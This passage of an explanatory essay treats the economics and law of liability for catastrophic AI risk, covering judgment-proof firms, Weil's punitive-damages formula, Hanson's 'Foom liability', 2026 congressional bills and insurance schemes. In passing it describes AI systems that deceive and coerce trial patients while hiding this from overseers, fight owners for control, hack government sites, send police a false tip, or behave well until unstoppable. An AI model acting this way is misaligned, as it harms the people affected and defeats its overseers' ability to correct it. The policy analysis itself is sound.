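# Present gains and deferred liability for catastrophic risks

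## How delay and shared responsibility change a risky choice

A company or person has deferred liability when they profit now from a risky act and may have to pay much later for harm it causes. Examples include an oil company drilling a well, a bank lending out its depositors' money, a utility running a nuclear reactor, and a laboratory releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model that it does not fully understand. Other parties may share the liability, and it may exceed everything the company owns. Economists and lawyers have worked since the 1980s on how these conditions change the decision to take a risk, and much of the debate over liability for AI disasters draws on their models.

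### The legal terms

Liability here means a legal duty to pay for harm to others. Most such duties come from tort law, which gives people a remedy for wrongful or injurious acts. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the main forms. Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The victim has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough, which usually excludes injuries that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused whether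 or not it took care, so the victim still has to prove causation but not carelessness. Sellers of defective products are the familiar American example.

A court that finds a company liable normally awards compensatory damages, a sum equal to the victim's loss. For especially bad conduct, it may add punitive damages to punish or deter. The economic case for compensatory damages is that a company expecting to pay for all the harm it does will weigh that harm like any other cost of business.

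Limited liability is a rule of company law, separate from the rules on care and causation, under which a company's owners can lose only what they invested in it. If the company's assets run out, victims cannot collect the remainder from its shareholders. Critics complain that the rule encourages corporations to ignore the harms they cause, and defenders reply that without it a person could lose her life savings by buying one share. Verstein, in *Incorporating Responsibility*, thinks both sides are plainly right.

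### What the company expects to pay

Suppose a company must decide whether to take some risky step. The cost that it expects from liability is

*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *p* is the chance of disaster that the step adds, *q* is the chance that a court then holds the company liable, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm *h* and the company's assets *y*. The last part allows for delay: *t* is the number of years before the company pays, and *r* is the yearly rate at which it discounts future money. Society's expected loss is simply *p* × *h*, provided that the disaster, if it happens, follows soon after the step. A company that looks only to its profits goes ahead whenever the gain exceeds its own expected cost, whatever the cost to everyone else.

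Suppose a company with $30 billion in assets can release an AI model early. Early release would gain it $2 billion but add 2 percentage points to the chance of a $200 billion disaster. The added risk has an expected cost to society of $4 billion, twice what the company gains.

| What the company allows for | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment, certain and immediate | 0.02 × $200 billion | $4 billion |
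| Assets of only $30 billion | 0.02 × $30 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Also an even chance of escaping liability | $0.6 billion × 0.5 | $0.3 billion |
| Also payment eight years later, discounted at 10 percent | $0.3 billion ÷ 2.14 | about $0.14 billion |

The company releases. By the last row it counts about 3.5 cents of each dollar of harm that it expects to cause.

The figures are invented, but these conclusions do not depend on them. Because the factors multiply, fixing one of them may not be enough. A company with $200 billion could pay for the whole disaster, but with an even chance of escaping liability and an eight-year delay, it would expect to pay only $0.93 billion and would still release. Increasing the award also does not help once it exceeds the company's assets. The textbook remedy for an even chance of escape is to double the damages, which works on a company that can pay double.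 The company with $30 billion would lose the same amount whether damages were $200 billion or $400 billion.

Escaping a judgment and being unable to pay one are different failures. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that the literature has used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and they propose to distinguish the terms. Both problems can occur in the same business. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), providers of AI legal services limit their liability by contract, and the cost of proving an individual case deters many claims. The providers are also often young companies with little money, so a client who wins may still collect only part of the loss.

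### Firms that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard analysis. He observed that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings liability of $30,000, since either would take all the injurer's assets. A firm may therefore take up an activity that costs society more than it is worth. Shavell imagines an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the utility has only $100 million to lose. Once it has built the plant, the utility may also spend too little on running it safely.

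The point about safety is easiest to show with the later model in Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Let *x* be spending on care, *h* the size of the harm, and *p*(*x*) its probability, which falls as care rises, though by less with each further dollar. Society's total cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, is lowest where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. An injurer who can lose only *y* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so he stops where one more dollar of care saves him one dollar of expected payment. At that point, another dollar of care would still prevent *h*/*y* dollars of expected harm to others. For the AI company, *h*/*y* is 200 divided by 30, so it will turn down any precaution that prevents less than about $6.70 of expected harm per dollar.

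Shavell found the loss of care less pronounced under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose, in the example, that a test costing $0.5 billion would halve the added risk, from 2 points to 1. The test prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so a well-informed court would count it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the test reduces the company's expected liability by only 0.01 × $30 billion, or $0.3 billion, so the company skips it. Under negligence, a company that has run the test owes nothing even if disaster strikes. The test therefore saves the company the full $0.6 billion in expected liability from the added risk, and the company runs it.

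The advantage of negligence has limits. With assets below $25 billion, the company would skip the test under negligence too, and so would the $30 billion company if it had an even chance of escaping liability. Shavell also assumes that courts know the right level of care. Finally, negligence doesn't discourage the company from releasing after the test. The remaining expected harm of $2 billion and the $0.5 billion spent on testing together exceed the $2 billion gain, but the company still releases because it owes nothing for the remaining harm.

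Shavell argues that a firm in this position has little reason to insure itself. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. An injurer who is strongly averse to risk may still buy cover, provided his assets are not too small. An injurer who cares only about the average outcome, as economists usually assume of large firms, will buy none. In the 2005 article, Shavell considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000, whereas $500,000 of cover would cost $5,000.

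The firm can also choose how much it has at stake. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that secured lenders rank ahead of tort victims in bankruptcy, so a company that replaces its owners' capital with secured loans leaves less for victims to claim. A parent company can do much the same by putting a dangerous business in a subsidiary with few assets. Liability is therefore limited in practice even where no statute caps it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this to defend an explicit legal cap, so long as the cap is well above what the company could otherwise pay.

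Customers avoid products they can recognise as dangerous, which gives companies a reason to be careful besides liability. The analysis above leaves this out, so it is too pessimistic about some kinds of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic literature and finds that market forces partly substitute for liability when the victims are the firm's own customers. They do so much less when the victims are strangers, who have no business to take elsewhere. Disasters mostly harm strangers, and for environmental harm Trout cites strong field evidence that firms unable to pay damages take more risk.

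### Can the threat of bankruptcy make a firm too careful?

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a firm near insolvency may take too much care as well as too little. In Shavell's model, injurers take care through effort, as a driver does by paying attention, and this does not reduce their assets. But a railway that installs crossing gates spends money, and if an accident then bankrupts it, that money would otherwise have gone to the victims. The victims therefore bear part of the cost of the gates, which can lead the railway to spend too much on them. Beard also concluded that a richer firm does not necessarily take more care than a poorer one.

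*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives the clearest account of the difference. A firm with assets *A* that spends *x* on care has only *A* − *x* left to lose, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)(*A* − *x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. Each dollar spent on care reduces what the firm would pay after an accident by a dollar, so that dollar costs the firm only 1 − *p* dollars on average. This works as a subsidy to care. The effect that Shavell described works in the opposite direction, because the firm has less at stake than the full harm and so gains less than society does from preventing an accident.

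Comparing the firm's stopping point with society's gives an exact test of which effect is stronger. The firm overspends on care only if, at the level of care that is best for society, its remaining assets exceed a fraction 1 − *p* of the harm, where *p* is the chance of an accident. If that chance is 50 percent, a firm able to pay for 70 percent of the harm will overspend. If it is 2 percent, the firm would need remaining assets of more than 98 percent of the harm. The AI company can cover at most 15 percent, so it would overspend only if disaster were more than 85 percent likely.

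Beard's result is therefore sound but has little bearing on rare disasters. Shavell made the same observation in a footnote in 2005, and Trout applies it to AI catastrophes. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) also shows that overspending arises only for measures that make an accident less likely. A firm too poor to pay for the harm spends nothing on measures that only make the accident smaller. A company with $30 billion gains nothing if an emergency plan shrinks the disaster from $200 billion to $100 billion, because it is bankrupt either way. Such a firm may drop these measures and spend too much on prevention instead.

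### When delay distorts the choice

Whether delay makes a liability smaller depends on what is delayed, who discounts it, and at what rate.

If a disaster happens soon but litigation takes eight years, a company that owes $200 billion can earn a return on the money in the meantime. If it earns 10 percent a year and the court adds interest at the same rate, the award grows to about $429 billion. That is worth $200 billion to the company at the outset, so the delay makes no difference. If the court adds only 5 percent, a company certain of liability and able to pay expects to lose $2.8 billion instead of $4 billion. *On the Judicial Interest Rate* disputes lawyers' usual view that the court's rate is neutral. It argues that the two sides usually have different uses for the money, so one rate cannot compensate both exactly, and one side may profit from prolonging the case.

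Interest on the award does little, however, if the company cannot pay the award to begin with. For such a judgment-proof firm, what happens to its assets during the delay matters more than the interest rate. The last row of the table assumes that the company owns $30 billion at the end of the eight years, as it did at the start. If it had retained its earnings and grown at 10 percent a year, it would own about $64 billion, and the delay would have cost the victims nothing in present value. The victims would find less than $30 billion if the company had drawn down its assets to pay shareholders.

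Suppose the disaster itself comes eight years after release and the company pays as soon as it happens. Society's loss is then also in the future. If society also discounts at 10 percent, both it and a fully solvent company value the expected harm at $1.87 billion, and early release for a gain of $2 billion is worthwhile for both. If society discounts at 3 percent, it values the harm at $3.16 billion while the company still values it at $1.87 billion, so the company releases early and society is worse off. The gap between the two discount rates causes this distortion, which grows with every year of delay. The gap is likely to be large at a young company with impatient investors.

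Owners can also escape liability if their company dissolves and distributes its assets long enough before a claim is made. Many products and processes cause latent harm, which appears years after the act that caused it. Hansmann and Kraakman reported that state law commonly leaves shareholders exposed for only three to five years after dissolution. If owners dissolved their company two years after a risky release, their exposure would end five to seven years after the release, and a claim in the eighth year would cost them nothing. Even while still exposed, a Delaware stockholder owes no more than he received in the dissolution, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 282* (2026).

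This escape suits owners who can sell the company's assets piecemeal, because a buyer who takes over the business as a going concern may also take over its liabilities. A dissolved company can also be sued for longer than its shareholders can. Stigi and Hill, in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Receiver is Required to Defend Lawsuits*, report a 2013 ruling that the state's dissolution statute sets no general time limit on claims against such a company, so it can still be sued decades later. But if the company has given its money away, victims who win can collect only from what is left. Even when a company never dissolves, victims can go uncompensated if the deadline for suing passes before they know they have been hurt.

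The sociologist John Downer, whom Trout quotes, argues that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so organisations struggle to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. An executive who earns a bonus on this year's $2 billion and expects to leave in four years has no personal stake in a bill that arrives in eight, unless the executive holds shares in the company and its investors foresee the bill and mark the price down today. How far investors and managers consider costs that may be decades away is an empirical question.

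### When several parties contribute to the harm

Responsibility is shared when several people or firms contribute to a harm and each can expect only part of the blame or cost. In the model, a company's share of the damages replaces the full harm. If a court divides $200 billion equally among ten companies, each owes $20 billion, and the AI company's expected cost (before accounting for escape or delay) falls from $0.6 billion to $0.4 billion. If there are only four companies, each owes $50 billion. That is still more than the AI company owns, so its expected cost stays at $0.6 billion, but the victims recover much more because they can draw on the assets of four companies.

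Sharing responsibility also lowers the chance that a court holds anyone liable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that favours halting development of AI that could escape human control, argues that fault will be hard to trace because the systems are complex, nobody fully understands how they work, and many parties may have contributed to a dangerous one. A victim who must prove which party's carelessness caused the injury may be unable to prove it against any of them. It takes experiments to determine whether people also feel less responsible in a group and so take less care.

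*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broadly human abilities. A catastrophe would strike the leader and the follower alike, so the expected loss from it cancels out when a company compares leading with following. Even a company that cares about catastrophe therefore finds that holding back gives up the reward for leading without reducing the danger. That conclusion depends on the rival going ahead regardless and on its system being about as dangerous.

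Liability could in principle break the deadlock, because a payment that only the deploying company makes does not cancel out. In the same model, the larger the payment, the more valuable deployment has to be before a company goes ahead. But a payment due only after an existential catastrophe is useless, because nobody would be left to pay or collect it. The trigger has to be an earlier event that a court or auditor can observe, such as deploying a system without an independent safety certificate.

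### Four answers

Shavell ended his 1986 article with a list of remedies: compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parties connected with the injurer, direct regulation of safety, and criminal penalties. He found a drawback in each and suspected that a combination would work best. Proposals for advanced AI fall into four groups.

One group of proposals would make developers, the companies that build AI models, strictly liable for all the harm they risk. *Keep the Future Human* would also make executives personally liable. A second group would secure the money in advance through deposits, shared funds or, as Trout proposes, strict but capped liability with compulsory insurance. A third group would rely less on payment after the event and have public authorities control what companies do before harm occurs. The last group would rely on existing law or limit liability further.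 For example, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give developers who join a private oversight scheme a safe harbour from tort suits over their users' misuse of a model.

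## The case for making developers pay for all the harm they risk

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked out this position in the most detail. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), he proposes that AI companies should expect to pay for about as much harm as they expect to cause, including harm from disasters that no court could deal with afterwards. That would take two changes to American tort law. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, and courts would add punitive damages after a near miss to reflect the disaster that did not happen. A near miss is a harm that the company can afford to compensate but that came from the same failing as an uninsurable risk. A risk is uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

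### Harm that no known precaution prevents

A victim who sues for negligence must identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with advanced AI. A developer might run every known test, release its model, and then find that it causes harm through a tendency none of the tests could detect. Withholding the model would have prevented the harm, but current law does not treat that as a reasonable precaution, so the developer owes nothing. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the same doubt about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties, negligence may be the wrong framework.

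This gap can exclude a lot of harm. In the earlier example of an early release, it excluded the $2 billion of expected harm that remained after the safety test. Under strict liability, a company able to pay in full would count that harm and hold the model back. It would also have a reason to look for precautions that courts don't know about, since any that worked would save it money.

Weil sees two routes to strict liability. A state legislature could impose it for a defined set of AI harms, or courts could extend their existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities. That rule covers uncommon activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil would apply it to training and deploying systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. Few companies do this, so it could count as uncommon even though, as a defendant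 would point out, millions of people use AI.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, lists drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that gives its model away cannot supervise how people use it and earns nothing from them to cover the risk. A developer that sells its model to hospitals or banks, and is liable for how they use it, may prefer to run the service itself.

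### Charging for disasters that leave nobody to sue

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still need someone to sue who can pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay, so an injurer with an even chance of escaping liability should pay double the harm when held liable. They also warn against setting damages higher than this, which leads companies to waste money on precautions or withdraw useful products.

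The rule does not work for human extinction, where the chance of payment is zero, or for any smaller catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. Making several parties jointly liable, so that victims could collect the whole sum from any one of them, would not help much. Weil estimates that this would raise the largest payable award by less than tenfold. He therefore attaches the charge to an earlier event, after which the company can still pay.

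His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it has trouble recruiting patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of telling its human overseers. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their losses are ordinary, but a system willing to deceive people to finish a task might have done far worse with more ability or wider goals. The company could not have been confident beforehand that the system would reveal this failing without causing greater harm.

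### Weil's calculation

Weil gives the punitive damages *S* for a particular plaintiff as

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

The calculation starts from *N*, the uninsurable harm that could be expected from the company's conduct when it trained or deployed the system. If the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, *N* is a millionth of the value of avoiding extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess safety rules, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so *N* is $80 billion.

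The court then works out how much of *N* to charge in this case. It divides the plaintiff's compensatory damages (*CP*) by all the compensable harm expected from the company's conduct (*CT*) to get the plaintiff's share.

The last fraction adjusts for whether fixing the cause of this injury would also have reduced the larger risk. *EP* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury by 1 percent. If measures that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

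Suppose a medical AI system is expected to do equal amounts of harm by deceiving patients and by misreading their scans, and the elasticities are 1 for deception and 0.2 for misread scans, so the average is 0.6. Compared with the punitive damages that the first two terms alone would give, a deceived patient would get about 1.67 times as much, and a patient with a misread scan would get a third as much. Deception would then account for five-sixths of the expected punitive damages. The weight changes how the damages are divided between cases, but the expected total remains *N*.

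Weil uses *CT* loosely in a way that matters a great deal. He defines it as an expected total, but he also suggests that courts could add up the harm a system had done by the time its maker withdrew it. Suppose a release has a 0.01 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, so that *N* is $10 billion, and a 5 percent chance of a single near miss that costs its victims $1 billion and leads to an award. The expected compensable harm before release is $50 million. The victims' $1 billion is twenty times that, so the formula gives punitive damages of twenty times *N*, or $200 billion.

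If the court instead counts the harm actually done, *CP* and *CT* are both $1 billion and the award is $10 billion. A company with a 5 percent chance of paying $10 billion expects to pay $0.5 billion, a twentieth of the harm it risks. With the $200 billion award, it expects to pay $10 billion, which equals the harm it risks, as Weil wants.

### When the award exceeds what the company owns

An award of $200 billion would bankrupt the company in the earlier example, which has $30 billion in assets. Weil would therefore require companies to carry liability insurance, and more of it for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A fair premium for a 5 percent chance of a $200 billion claim is $10 billion, which equals the expected harm, and the company would have to pay it before release. This assumes that an insurer could write such a policy.

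Even without insurance, the threat of having to pay after a near miss would do some good. The company would expect to lose 5 percent of its $30 billion in assets, or $1.5 billion. If it had to pay only after the catastrophe itself, it would expect to lose 0.01 percent, or $3 million. The first loss is five hundred times as large because the near miss is five hundred times as likely as the catastrophe.

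Bankruptcy does change what the company gains from each kind of precaution, however. The table leaves out the victims' own compensation.

| Chance of near miss | Chance of catastrophe | Punitive award | Expected payment if the company can pay in full | Expected payment with $30 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | $200 billion | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2.5% | 0.01% | $400 billion | $10 billion | $0.75 billion |
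| 5% | 0.005% | $100 billion | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | 0.01% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

A company that can pay in full saves nothing in punitive damages by halving the chance of a near miss if the catastrophe stays just as likely, because the award doubles. It saves $5 billion by halving the risk of catastrophe. The company with $30 billion has the opposite incentives, saving $0.75 billion by halving the chance of a near miss and nothing by halving the risk of catastrophe, because the award would bankrupt it either way. Without insurance, Weil's calculation gives this company the intended incentives only if the chance of a near miss is at least one in three, because the award is then at most $30 billion.

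### Hanson's simpler formula

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had proposed a scheme of the same kind a year earlier, in a 2023 blog post called *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that it soon overpowers everyone else. Hanson thought this unlikely, but he suggested strict liability and extra damages for smaller harms that resembled it. The damages would be

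*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*k*

where *H* is the victims' harm, *M* is a fixed sum, *F* is a multiplier greater than 1, and *k* counts how many of eight warning signs helped to cause the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, fighting the owners for control, and stealing other people's property. If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, a harm of $10 million with three of the signs would cost the owner $160 million. With all eight it would cost $5.12 billion.

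Juries would find this much easier to apply, because they would count features of the incident instead of estimating the probability of extinction. But whoever chose *M* and *F* would make that estimate for them, once and for every company. Two developers whose systems showed the same signs would owe the same amount, even if one had made catastrophe a hundred times less likely. Under Weil's formula, the safer developer would owe a hundredth as much, other things being equal.

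One clear advantage of Hanson's fixed sum is that developers would pay even for incidents that do almost no damage. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, so nobody processed them, and the police never investigated the tip. In Weil's formula, *CP* would be close to zero for such an incident, and so would the award. In Hanson's, *M* would still apply if somebody had grounds to sue.

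### Too few warnings, or hidden ones

Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly if near misses were rare, or if AI company leaders expected them to be. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI firms have disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked outside systems, including government websites. This is some evidence that near misses are not rare.

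The systems that reveal their failings early may not be the most dangerous ones. Weil himself suggests that the clinical-trial system may have revealed its failing because it had narrow goals, planned only a short way ahead or understood little about its situation. A system without those limits might behave well until nobody could stop it, and then there would be no earlier lawsuit in which to make the developer pay for the risk. Weil again proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer may take the danger seriously when the company's executives don't. But the insurer would also expect to pay little if the only likely harm were a catastrophe after which nobody could bring a claim.

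Companies might also suppress small incidents without reducing the large risk, for instance by training a model to avoid the specific tricks that led to lawsuits. Weil acknowledges this danger and therefore wants the elasticity to be weighted heavily. The elasticity directs punitive damages towards the injuries most closely tied to catastrophe. But *EP* is divided by an average, so if every near miss is only loosely tied to catastrophe, the fraction is still about 1 and the weight changes nothing. *CT* is the better protection because it shrinks as near misses become rarer, which raises the award for each one left. That protection fails if a company eliminates near misses altogether or cannot pay the larger award.

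A company facing a $200 billion award for a $1 billion injury would have a strong reason to settle quietly and say nothing. No one has shown that Anthropic had such a motive in its case, yet the affected governments heard about it only months later. Kahn reports that Anthropic seems to have found the incidents itself while reviewing old logs, and that the White House then ordered AI companies to disclose any such incident immediately. Large punitive damages would probably have to be paired with a firm duty to report.

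### Estimating the risk in court

To find *N*, a jury would have to estimate the probability of human extinction or something close to it. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model was capable of taking it, and then the chance that it would do so if capable. If both were 1 percent, the model would have a 0.01 percent chance of taking that route. Adding up the expected harm from all the routes would give a minimum for *N*, because the evaluators may have missed some.

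The jury would have to judge the probability of a catastrophe by what the company knew, or reasonably should have known, when it trained or deployed the model. If only actual knowledge counted, companies would have a reason not to look for risks. The near miss itself would not count as evidence of the probability, because it came later. It is also mixed evidence. A near miss makes it more likely that the system had a serious flaw, but less likely that this system will go on to cause a catastrophe, since its maker will probably recall it. Jurors who have just spent weeks hearing about the near miss may find it hard to disregard.

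Trout objects that the courts' estimates would be very noisy. If reasonable experts put the risk in the example between 0.001 and 0.1 percent, the award could be from $20 billion to $2 trillion. Weil replies that there doesn't have to be a single correct figure, and that a jury with expert help can pick one within the range that a reasonable person would have reached.

That reply is good enough for a solvent company that cares about averages, as long as juries err equally in both directions. It is weaker for a company that might go bankrupt. Suppose the harm was $30 billion and juries were equally likely to award $10 billion or $50 billion. The average award would equal the harm, but a company with only $30 billion would pay either $10 billion or $30 billion, which averages $20 billion.

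### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

Weil's proposal conflicts with existing law on punitive damages in two ways. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, not for ordinary negligence or under strict liability, and he finds no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He argues that courts have the power to change both rules but thinks legislatures are more likely to do it. Neither can change the limits on punitive damages that the US Supreme Court has drawn from the constitutional guarantee of due process.

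In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few awards would be lawful if the punitive damages were ten or more times the compensation, but left room for exceptions where especially bad conduct had caused only a small loss. In the example, the victims of the near miss lost $1 billion, so the usual limit would allow about $9 billion in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $200 billion that the formula requires.

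*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is a more basic obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages and about $821,000 in compensation. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, although it may consider the danger to them when judging how bad the conduct was. Nearly all of *N* is possible harm to people outside the case. Juries may count harm that might have happened, but only to the plaintiff. If $100 trillion of harm fell equally on eight billion people, each plaintiff's share would be $12,500.

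Supporters can answer that due process is partly about fair notice, which a statute setting out the formula in advance would give. The Court has also been more lenient with penalties fixed by statute. In 1919 it upheld a $75 penalty against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, more than a hundred times the loss. But the Philip Morris decision also rested on a company's right to defend itself against each person it has supposedly harmed. A developer could at least contest the estimate of *N* with its own experts, and the Court has not decided whether that would be enough. Under these precedents, courts would find it very hard to adopt Weil's formula without a statute. A statute would have a better chance, but the Court could still strike it down.

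### The bills of autumn 2026

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, by October 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, while experts doubted that existing law covered agents acting against their makers' wishes. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflicts over who would pay. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law could already support some claims. Roll Call reports that he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable and warned that hacking laws might fail in some cases because they require proof of intent, a test written for human offenders.

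Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill covers only hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes criminal and civil liability for the agents' operators and developers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the standards. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable for reckless use of an agent that caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they had no reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

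Hawley has described the test for developers as reckless design, which would be harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable safeguards. Both tests require the developer to be at fault. The bill would therefore ease the problem of intent that Ohm raised but leave the gap that Weil complains of, since a developer that took every reasonable safeguard would owe nothing for a hack those safeguards could not prevent. The bill also would not help the patients in Weil's clinical-trial example, because that example does not involve hacking.

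On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. How far such a law would achieve Weil's proposal depends on whether victims would still have to prove carelessness and whether courts could make developers pay for disasters that had not happened. At the end of October, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, was still calling for changes to make AI companies answer for catastrophic risks.

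## The case for insurance, deposits and shared funds

Under Weil's scheme, a company pays only after something has gone wrong, with compulsory insurance as a fallback for companies that could not afford the award. Other writers would start with financial security requirements, which are rules that a firm must hold insurance, a bond or assets before it may act. Their main argument is that a company that must pay for a risk this year can still change its plans, and the people who chose the risk are still there to bear the cost. The money is also in place before any harm occurs, so victims do not have to seek it through bankruptcy proceedings.

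### Turning a distant judgment into a premium

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, for which it would certainly be liable. A precaution costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 0.4 percent. Suppose too that the law may require $20 billion of cover, and that insurers charge a fair premium, equal to the claims they expect to pay.

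| | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million expected loss | $20 million expected loss + $100 million = $120 million |
| $20 billion of cover | $200 million premium | $80 million premium + $100 million = $180 million |

The precaution prevents $120 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. A developer without insurance skips it, because it would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $30 million, but an insured developer buys it, because the premium falls by the full $120 million. As in Shavell's analysis, the law has to require the developer to buy insurance, because having neither insurance nor the precaution costs the developer least.

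Insurance premiums are due every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Trout sees this as a partial remedy for the problem of managers' short careers, since an executive who will leave before a disaster must still budget for this year's premium.

The premium does not reflect harm above the policy's limit. If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the insurer would still pay at most $20 billion, so it would charge the same premium. Beyond that limit, the developer has only its own $5 billion at stake.

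The developer also gets the discount only if the insurer can tell that it has taken the precaution. Otherwise, the premium is the same either way and the developer saves nothing by taking it. Without insurance, the developer stood to save $30 million, so insurance has weakened its incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. In the example, insurance strengthens that incentive only if the premium falls by more than a quarter of the true fall in expected claims, and the developer buys the precaution only if the premium falls by more than five-sixths of it.

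Making the company pay first gives some protection. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover to begin only once the company has used up its own assets. The developer would then lose its $5 billion before the insurer paid anything, so it would have $30 million to gain from the precaution even if the insurer did not notice it.

### Deposits, bonds and minimum assets

Instead of buying insurance, a company can deposit money with a regulator to show that it will be able to pay. It can also buy a bond from a surety, a firm that pays if the company does not and then tries to recover the money from the company. A minimum-asset rule is less strict, because the company keeps its money and only has to prove that it owns enough.

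Deposits and asset rules are attractive mainly because a developer with $20 billion of its own at stake would buy the $100 million precaution without being inspected. A bond is closer to insurance. If the developer owned only $5 billion, the surety would bear most of a $20 billion loss and would have to judge the risk much as an insurer does.

Deposits are expensive. If the money earns 4 percent with the regulator and could have earned 10 percent in the business, tying up $20 billion costs $1.2 billion a year, six times the fair premium. A developer with $5 billion could not make the deposit, so the rule would shut it down even if its work was worth the risk. An asset rule also doesn't bring the cost of a disaster forward. The company loses the assets only if the disaster happens, so a manager with a short horizon sees no yearly bill that falls as the company takes more care.

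Economic theory does not settle whether regulators should require firms to hold minimum assets or insurance. In Trout's reading, asset requirements may work better when a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the size. Evans and Gilpatric, in a 2017 model that he discusses, add that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its assets. A firm may therefore take more care than its assets alone would suggest if its main risk is a ruinous judgment, but it will cut safety spending to survive if its main risk is running out of cash. In the second case, they favour asset requirements and object that insurance delays the cost of liability. Trout replies that premiums bring part of that cost forward, and that a higher asset threshold would leave more firms close to closure.

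### An insurer that the developers own

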